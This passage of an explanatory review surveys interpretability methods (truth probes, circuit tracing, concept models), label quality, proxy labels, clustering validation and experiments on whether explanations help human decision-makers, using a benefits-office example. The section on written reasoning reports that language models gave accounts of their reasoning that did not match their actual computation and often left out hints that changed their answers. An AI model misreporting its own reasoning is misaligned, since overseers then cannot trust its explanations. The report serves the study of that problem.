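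The method turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. After removing the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements, it trains a probe that gives the first a probability p⁺ and the second p⁻. The loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement, since it is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model besides truth would be consistent in this way.

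In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe can do this by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and reversing them otherwise. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

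In one experiment, researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. K-means and a method based on the direction of greatest variation had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed", as had many runs of contrast-consistent search. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

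The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent difference. A benefits file includes many competing opinions, such as those of a previous caseworker or an angry neighbour, and an unsupervised search could pick up any of them. Even after a successful search, someone must still decide which side means "true" and which means "false", because the loss is the same if the two are swapped. Researchers used known answers to decide this in their evaluations.

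*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately. This removes differences like the one between "Banana" and "Shed" before the search begins. It helps with distractions that divide the data into clear groups, but it doesn't separate what the model treats as true from what it predicts some character would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to remain for later unsupervised methods.

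### Circuits and written reasoning

Probes and features describe what a model encodes at one point, while researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow how the model gets from input to output. They replace parts of the network with sparse features and graph which features drive which others for a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped to produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

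Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation. An office that must explain every decision could not rely on this method. The graphs are also made of features found without labels, which people named afterwards.

Written reasoning is much easier to obtain. Many language models produce a series of steps before the answer, and a caseworker can read them without special tools. But the steps are also output, and they may not match the computation that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one path that approximated the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model generated a description of the school method of carrying the one.

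In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. There is reason to expect some mismatch between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer, since rewarding a correct final answer in training doesn't correct the steps that lead up to it.

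Written reasoning can still help as a justification. If the model writes that claim D exceeds the savings limit by 500 euros, the caseworker can look up the limit and the bank statement. She then has a reason she can defend, whether or not the model reached its answer that way.

### Large networks trained with labels

The clearest test of whether labels make the inside of a large network easier to read would be to train two networks of the same size and form, one with labels and one without, and compare how well people can read them. The simulations by Reizinger and colleagues come close. With ten factors, a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.97 from networks trained on class labels, and 0.93 from networks trained to predict each example's own number. When the factors followed a distribution that broke the theorem's assumptions, both kinds of training gave 0.85. Class labels therefore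 helped a little or not at all, though the networks were small and R² measures how much information can be recovered, not how well a person understands it.

Labels can do more if developers apply them to the inside of a network as well as to its outputs. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, review networks that first predict a set of concepts and then base the answer on them. In a system that grades knee X-rays, the concepts might include the space in the joint and bony growths on the thigh bone. A developer with concept labels minimizes

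error on the final answer + λ × error on the concepts.

A doctor who sees that the network has misjudged the joint space can correct that value and get a new grade, which no attribution method allows. The drawback is that somebody has to label every concept in every training image, although developers have begun using language models for part of this work.

Other networks in the survey learn their concepts without concept labels. Sinha and Zhang call this unsupervised, but these networks still train on labels for the final answer, such as the grade of the knee. The doctor understands the grade but has to interpret the network's intermediate numbers herself. Sinha and Zhang regard such concepts as less trustworthy because nobody controls what they stand for. A network trained on labeled answers can therefore be as difficult to interpret internally as a sparse autoencoder.

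Concept labels don't remove the difficulty completely either. The number for "joint space" can carry information that helps to predict the grade but has nothing to do with the joint space, a fault known as concept leakage. Sinha and Zhang also describe experiments in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the network still gave values for it. The benefits office could run the same test on a model with a concept called "undeclared savings" by deleting every mention of savings from a file and checking whether the number falls.

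## Checking accuracy with labels and without them

A caseworker who understands a score still needs to know how often such scores are wrong. If the benefits office has labels, it can hide some from the system, compare its predictions with them, and count the mistakes. Without labels, it can examine groups or alarms in other ways, but it can't count mistakes until someone checks some cases.

### The held-out test

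Suppose caseworkers have checked 5,000 claims and found 500 of them overpaid. The office trains a model on 4,000 claims and holds out the other 1,000, of which 100 were overpaid. The model flags 120 of the held-out claims, and 72 of those were overpaid, so its precision is 72/120, or 60%. Its recall, the share of overpaid claims that it flagged, is 72/100, or 72%. The office can also check calibration. If the model is well calibrated, caseworkers should have found overpayments in about 62% of the claims that score about 62%.

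Because training never used the 1,000 verdicts, the model can't do well by memorizing them. Developers can lose this protection by accident. If one claimant has claims in both the training set and the test set, the model may get the test claim right by using details it learned about that claimant. If a developer tries fifty models and reports the best test result, some of that result is luck. Careful developers therefore keep all of a person's records in the same set, choose between models with a separate validation set, and use the test set only at the end.

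The test works the same way for a five-item scorecard and a network with billions of parameters, and nobody has to understand either model to run it. Labels therefore help far more with checking a model's accuracy than with explaining how it works. But the result applies only to claims like those held out, and it depends on the labels being correct. If caseworkers opened these 5,000 files because something looked odd, precision and recall may be quite different among unopened claims.

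### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets that researchers commonly use to test models of images, text and sound. A program first picked out cases whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five paid online workers then checked each suspect case, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

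On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. In ImageNet, the best-known set of photographs, it was about 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag. Labels were also counted as wrong for different reasons. Most workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 photographs. For the rest, they saw both suggested objects, saw neither, or disagreed.

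Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets that Northcutt and colleagues studied closely. On the mislabelled images, however, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and with the corrected labels less often. The researchers calculated that the smaller ResNet-18 network would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

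The benefits office could choose the wrong model for the same reason. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 test labels are wrong because caseworkers regularly overlook one kind of undeclared income.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 950 correct labels | 900 times | 890 times |
| Agrees with the 50 wrong labels | 40 times | 20 times |
| Accuracy the office measures | 94% | 91% |
| Real accuracy | 91% | 92% |

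Model 1 scores best on the test because it has learned to make the same mistakes the caseworkers consistently make. Random typing errors would distort the comparison less, since no model can learn to predict them and they lower every model's score by a similar amount.

### Proxy labels and changed conditions

A test can also mislead when every label is accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The program uses one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Cost is a proxy label for how much care the patient needs.

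The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with scores just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underrate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

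A held-out test against costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, which gave them other labels to test against. They then trained three new models on different labels and tested them on a third of the data that they had held out. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

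| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models find patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer could defend any of them on overall performance. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the manufacturer to try a label that combined health with cost. With that label, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same score, fell from 48,772 to 7,758 in national data. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether an organization is justified in basing its decisions on a given label.

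Even with good labels, a test only measures how well a model matches past decisions. Suppose the office used to allow savings of up to 2,000 euros and now allows 5,000. Its logistic regression still gives claim D a 62% chance of overpayment, although the claim's savings of 3,000 euros are now within the limit. If the office repeats the test on old claims, it gets the same good result, because the old verdicts follow the old rule. It has to test the model on claims decided under the new rule, and it may wait months for enough verdicts.

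### Measures that need no labels

An office that has only grouped its claims has no answers to hold out. It can still ask whether the groups are compact and well separated. The statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed a common measure of this, the silhouette score, in 1987. For each case it is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the average distance to the other cases in the same group, and b is the average distance to the cases in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and developers usually average it over all cases.

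With savings in thousands of euros, claim A is 2 units from B, 10 from C and about 10.2 from D. If k-means groups A with B and C with D, A's average distance to the rest of its own cluster (a) is 2, and its average distance to the other cluster (b) is 10.1. This gives A a silhouette score (s) of 0.80, and the other three claims get the same score.

| How the office records savings | Score for {A, B} and {C, D} | Score for {A, C} and {B, D} |
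|---|---|---|
| In thousands of euros | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| In hundreds of euros | −0.19 | 0.53 |

As with k-means, changing the units reverses the result. With savings in thousands, grouping by months scores much better, although it leaves one overpaid claim in each group. The score can help the office decide whether three groups would be better separated than two, but it does not measure overpayment.

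Another check is stability. A developer draws 80% of the cases at random, clusters them, repeats this many times, and records how often each pair of cases ends up in the same group. A method called consensus clustering builds the final groups from these counts. If many pairs are grouped together in some runs and separated in others, the groups depend on which cases happened to be in the file, and the office shouldn't base decisions on them.

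Stable groups can still be arbitrary. If 10,000 claimants have identical savings and are spread evenly between 0 and 40 months on benefit, k-means set to find two groups will split them near 20 months in almost every sample, although claimants with 19 and 21 months are nearly alike. Resampling also can't reveal a fault that runs through the whole file, such as two branch offices counting months differently. To find such a fault, the developer needs data from another source.

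### Replicating four types of sepsis

A well-documented example from medicine is sepsis, life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Patients with sepsis differ so much that researchers have struggled to develop targeted treatments. In 2019, Seymour and colleagues used consensus k-means to divide emergency patients into four types, in a project called SENECA. Patients of the α type had the least organ dysfunction. Those of the β type were older, with more chronic illness and kidney trouble, those of the γ type had more inflammation, and those of the δ type had low blood pressure and signs of liver damage. The review *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* (2022) reports that the study covered 63,858 patients in three cohorts and linked the types to biological markers and mortality.

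Researchers can test such types on new patients by assigning each one to the nearest published centre. Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, did this for 549 patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals, and placed 27% in the α type and 25% in the β type. This shows that hospitals can apply the published centres to new patients, but the procedure would assign types even if no natural types existed, because every patient is nearest to some centre.

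A stricter test of the types is to cluster new patients from scratch and check whether the same groups appear. Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, did this with 48,246 hospital encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They followed the original method closely, using the same variables where available, repeated samples of 80% of the patients, and four groups. They then compared each site's own groups with the groups formed by assigning its patients to the SENECA centres.

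Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. The adjusted Rand index, which the comparisons of threshold trees also used, was between 0.21 and 0.27. The European sites' groupings also differed from one another. For the Stockholm patients, the index was 0.57 between Stockholm's groups and those from Oxford's centres, but only 0.32 between Stockholm's groups and those from Oslo's, even though patients at the three sites had broadly similar measurements.

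Later outcomes give a more favourable picture. Yoon and colleagues report these death rates in hospital within 28 days for the SENECA types:

| Patients | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2% | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| Stockholm | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Oxford | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Oslo | 10% | 19% | 18% | 44% |

The δ type has the highest death rate everywhere, so knowing that a patient belongs to it could tell a doctor something about that patient's risk. But Yoon and colleagues say such differences are to be expected when an algorithm divides patients by many clinical measurements. Almost any division that separates patients with failing organs from those with healthy ones will also produce groups with different death rates. The death rates can therefore show that the groups are useful for prediction, but not that sepsis has four types.

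Results from other studies are mixed. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* (2025) applied the types to patients from a trial of selenium and found no difference in long-term mortality between the types. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* (2026) found four clusters and matched each to a SENECA type. The two δ groups were the closest pair, at a distance of 2.87, and the two γ groups were the furthest apart, at 6.34. Matching always produces pairs, so giving the Indian groups the same Greek letters doesn't establish that they are the same types.

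The types may have failed to replicate in Europe for several reasons. More than 20% of the values were missing for 21 of the 29 variables in the SENECA data and for 13 in Stockholm. Patients may reach hospital at different stages of the illness in different countries. Yoon and colleagues tried only four groups, and another number might fit better. Patients with sepsis may also vary continuously and not fall into types at all.

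If a supervised model that predicted deaths from sepsis failed in Oslo, the hospital could count its errors by comparing its predictions with the actual deaths. The hospital can't check an unsupervised model's patient groups this way, because no record exists of each patient's true type. The kappa of 0.37 shows that Oslo's groups differ from SENECA's, but it doesn't show which set is right, if either is.

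### Auditing alarms

Alarms are easier to check than groups because each one concerns a case that somebody can investigate. Suppose a detector trained without labels scans 10,000 claims, of which 100 are overpaid, though the office doesn't know how many are. The detector flags 200 claims, and caseworkers who check them all find 60 overpayments. Its precision is 60/200, or 30%. A random selection of 200 claims would contain about two overpayments, so the detector found about 30 times as many.

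Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, but the office can't calculate this, because the other 40 overpayments are among 9,800 claims that nobody has opened. To estimate how many overpayments were missed, the office has to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. A sample of 500 would contain about two overpayments, which suggests about 39 in all 9,800 and a recall near the correct 60%.

But an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed overpayments runs from about 5 to about 141, so recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. A check of 500 claims would find no overpayments about one time in eight, and a careless office might then conclude that the detector misses nothing. A check of 2,000 claims would find about eight overpayments and narrow the range for recall to roughly 44–78%.

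Mistakes by the caseworkers can distort the estimate too. If they wrongly judge 1% of sound claims to be overpaid, the check of 500 will produce about five false findings as well as the two real ones. Seven findings in 500 would put the estimate of missed overpayments at 137 and lower the estimate of recall to 30%.

Overall accuracy is no substitute for these figures. The detector makes 140 false alarms and misses 40 overpayments, so it classifies 98.2% of the claims correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

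A supervised system needs the same audit if its labels come only from files that caseworkers chose to open. Its held-out test measures recall only among those files, so missed overpayments in unopened files don't lower the score. The audit also gives an office that started without labels its first 700. If the office wants to use these labels to train or test a supervised model, it should record which claims it chose at random, because overpayments are far more common among the flagged claims.

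### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can pass a held-out test by using a feature unrelated to the task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. They had mostly studied it in supervised systems before Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for it in anomaly detectors and in networks that learn representations without task labels. They released the study as a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025.

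The preprint's medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a network that encodes medical images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which were all negative because they were taken before the pandemic, with a more varied collection from GitHub that included both positive and negative cases.

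The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in none of the negative NIH images but in ten of the 25 negative GitHub images, or 40%. Because that sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%. Even a 21% error rate on these images would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool, and it can't be seen from the overall accuracy.

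To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP, which explains why a network represents two images as similar. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose the first number stands for printed text and the second for the lungs, and two X-rays are represented as (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, of which 6 comes from the text. BiLRP traces such contributions back through the network to pairs of regions in the two images. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from written annotations on the X-rays. The method did not need the diagnoses or the source of each image.

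The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from PubMedCLIP. All the positive training images came from GitHub, while 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the NIH. A network trained with diagnoses from the start might also have learned the marks that distinguish the two sources, but the researchers didn't train one for comparison.

The tests of general image models on photographs of trucks and fish did include a supervised network. One variation added a logo to every truck photograph, because the logo in the corner of some photographs had helped to identify garbage trucks. Other variations separated photographs of fish with people from those without. The figures are percentages of correct answers from a simple classifier built on each network.

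| Photographs | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Trucks with logo added | 80.5 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| All fish | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| Fish with people | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Fish without people | 82.5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the supervised network was generally more stable. It lost less than the others on images of fish with people, and BiLRP showed it responding to the fish itself. But on images of fish without people, it lost 4.3 points, more than any other network. SimCLR and BarlowTwins were no more affected by the logo than the supervised network. The supervised network also had the advantage of training on ImageNet's labels, which include these kinds of truck and fish. Earlier researchers had also found supervised networks relying on the same garbage-truck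 logos.

The features the networks emphasized depended on how they had learned. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and writing or a face in a picture often helps to identify the right caption. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. Both networks are unsupervised only in the broad sense, because people wrote the captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins use no text and learn to match two altered crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture tends to appear in both crops.

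The preprint's other main example is closer to the benefits office's alarm. An anomaly detector compared photographs of products, such as bottles and pills, with photographs of defect-free products. The researchers kept the five product types, out of 15, on which the detector did well. When they replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with one that gives a smoother picture, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

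The detector missed more defects because its score included both defects and fine visual noise. Suppose noise adds 20 to every product's score, a scratch adds 25, and the alarm sounds above 40. A scratched bottle scores 45 and sets it off. If smoother pictures reduce the noise to 5, the same bottle scores 30 and passes. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the Berlin research institute where most of the team works, also warns that cleaner data can stop a detector from raising the alarm in this way. A more sophisticated detector that compared features from a neural network also got worse, though by less.

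Both faults had fairly simple repairs. With the new resizing program, the first detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.80 to 0.93 when the researchers blurred all the pictures before training and testing. For CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five or ten parts restored accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0%, but removing twenty reduced it to 81.2%. They didn't try this on the X-ray model.

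BiLRP and similar methods helped find these faults, but the researchers still needed labelled images of trucks and defects to measure the damage and confirm the repairs. They also had to judge which features were irrelevant to each task. Blurring might hide a hairline crack in another product, and a network that ignores printed text would be useless for reading a claimant's bank statements.

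## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation of claim D's 62% can describe the model accurately and still not help the caseworker decide whether to open the file. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without the explanation.

### The task and the comparison

Suppose the benefits office takes 30 old claims whose true status it knows and assigns caseworkers at random to three groups. One group sees only the files, another also sees the model's scores, and the third sees the files, the scores and an explanation of each score. Each caseworker then judges which claims were overpaid.

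If the office compares the last group with the caseworkers who had only the files, it can't tell whether the explanations or the scores helped. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) statistically combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who had predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had the predictions alone by only 0.09. If caseworkers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are 5.2 points and 0.9 points.

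Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Some ask participants to predict what the model will output for a new case, which tests whether they understand the model but not whether the model is right. Others check for overreliance by counting how often people catch the model's mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, defines overreliance in the usual way, as accepting a system's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A third outcome is the share of final decisions people get right with the system's help.

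Explanations can improve joint decisions even if people catch no more mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical system that is correct on 800 of 1,000 claims.

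| | Without explanations | With explanations | Always following the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 559 | 597 | 800 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 80 | 75 | 0 |
| Right decisions in total | 639 | 672 | 800 |

Explanations add 33 correct decisions because people accept more advice and most of the advice is correct. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the system were usually wrong, accepting more of its advice could make decisions worse.

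### Confidence and satisfaction

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring what they do with it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people believed it would produce the result they wanted. A claimant would therefore probably give a low rating to the statement that five fewer months on benefit would have removed her flag, even though it describes the model exactly.

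Domnich and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which how much people liked explanations did not match how well they understood the system. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals helped people understand the system's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident or trusting.

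Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays about the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so participants could have expected to do far better by always following it. An office that measured only its caseworkers' confidence would conclude from results like these that the explanations were working, even though accuracy had not improved.

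### Results for explained predictions

Haag's figure of 0.09 comes from experiments with 7,706 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because it was 0.05 and could have been zero in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that showed the importance of features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Counterfactuals are the easiest of the three to check against the model, but these results give no sign that this makes them more useful for deciding a case.

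The meta-analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and leaves out experiments that gave people explanations after a decision to help them with the next one. Results also varied, mostly because of a few unusual studies, so an average effect close to zero doesn't rule out a benefit in a particular job.

Several experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people agree with the system more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed a prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone. Writing the explanation to be extremely persuasive did not increase agreement further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

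Bansal, Wu and colleagues had found the same tendency in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged beer and book reviews and answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the advantage. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

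These explanations mostly came from separate methods or from text written to accompany a prediction, so an interpretable model might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with 3,800 participants in several experiments. Participants predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and the researchers either showed its weights or hid them.

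People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment. The benefits office could publish its logistic regression in full and run into the same problem. A caseworker busy checking that 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 3 − 3 equals 0.5 may not notice that the savings in the file belong to somebody else.

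### Comparing people, systems and the two together

A more demanding test is whether the person and the system do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with other kinds of AI.

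| Meta-analysis | Together, compared with people alone | Together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 | 0.53 | −0.35 |

AI helped people in both, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The 2026 figure for that comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

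Haag's estimate is the better guide to what explanations add, because he compared people who had an explanation with people who had the same kind of system without one. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, which seems to contradict Haag. But they measured the gain over people with no help, and compared experiments that offered explanations with different experiments that did not. The experiments with explanations may also have had better systems or easier tasks, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

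### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations can help people catch errors if they make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. In most of them, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it was wrong, if the maze was hard, since following a route the AI had marked took much less effort than solving the maze. They made little difference if the maze was easy. Explanations that were difficult to read helped less, and paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance.

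An attribution such as "savings contributed 0.5" describes the model, so the caseworker usually still has to investigate the claim to learn whether the office overpaid it. She can find out more quickly if the explanation gives a reason she can look up in the file, such as savings above the legal limit, whether or not the system learned from labels.

People may also need to find out afterwards whether the system was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment gave people 30 cases in a single session and never told them the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

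When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but that estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the change. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign feedback.

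The idea is plausible but would be hard for the benefits office to apply. A caseworker who opens a flagged claim soon learns whether the flag was right, but if she ignores the flag, she may never learn what she missed. The office could correct this by having somebody else check a random sample of dismissed flags and report back to the caseworkers.

### Looking for the item that does not belong

When an unsupervised method groups cases, there may be no right answer for participants to predict, but a researcher can ask whether a group makes sense to people who did not create it. In an intrusion test, participants see several items from one group and one from elsewhere, and try to find the intruder. This is easy when the group has an obvious common theme, but participants can only guess when it has none.

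Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised such a test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). A topic model is an unsupervised method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Given the benefits office's letters, it might produce a topic whose most likely words are "bank", "savings", "account", "interest" and "deposit". A researcher adds a word that is unlikely in this topic but common in another, such as "crutches", shuffles the list, and asks participants to find the added word. A participant who guesses will be right one time in six. In a second version, participants read part of a document and look for a topic that the model did not assign to it.

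Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. Developers usually judged such models by the probability they gave to documents held back from training. The model that generally did best by this measure produced topics in which people less often spotted the intruder, a word that did not belong. A better statistical fit therefore did not make topics easier to interpret, and sometimes they were harder. A developer who wants topics that caseworkers can use has to test them with caseworkers.

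Researchers now also use intrusion tests for concepts inside neural networks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained text classifiers to base their answers on 20 unlabelled concepts. During training, a language model tried to describe each concept and then use that description to mark the relevant words in new texts. The classifiers learned to favour concepts for which this worked.

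Forty-two participants then looked at sets of four highlighted texts and picked the one that did not share the concept. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the results, compared with those of three earlier methods, were:

| Texts | New method | Best earlier method | Worst earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90% | 83% | 63% |
| News articles | 90% | 77% | 68% |
| Hotel reviews | 77% | 67% | 48% |
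| Real and fake news on Twitter | 87% | 85% | 73% |
| Citations in scientific papers | 70% | 68% | 35% |

Three people judged each of the 20 concepts, so each percentage rests on 60 answers. In the last two rows, the new method beat the best earlier one by a single answer. But all the methods did better than guessing, so people can often recognize a concept that a network found without concept labels. The classifiers still learned from labels for the final answer, such as whether a film review was positive, which probably steered them towards concepts that matter for the task. The result may not hold for a system trained without any labels.

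Sun and colleagues also asked 24 people to predict the classifier's output. For beer reviews, participants' predictions were 81% accurate before they saw an explanation, 98% with the new method and 97% with one of the earlier methods. With that earlier method, their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13 even though their accuracy rose. The explanations showed how much each concept counted towards each possible answer, so participants may have been able to read off the output without understanding much about the classifier.

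Passing an intrusion test shows that a group has a theme people can recognize, but the model may not use that theme. Even the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks would probably pass.

### Rating descriptions of groups

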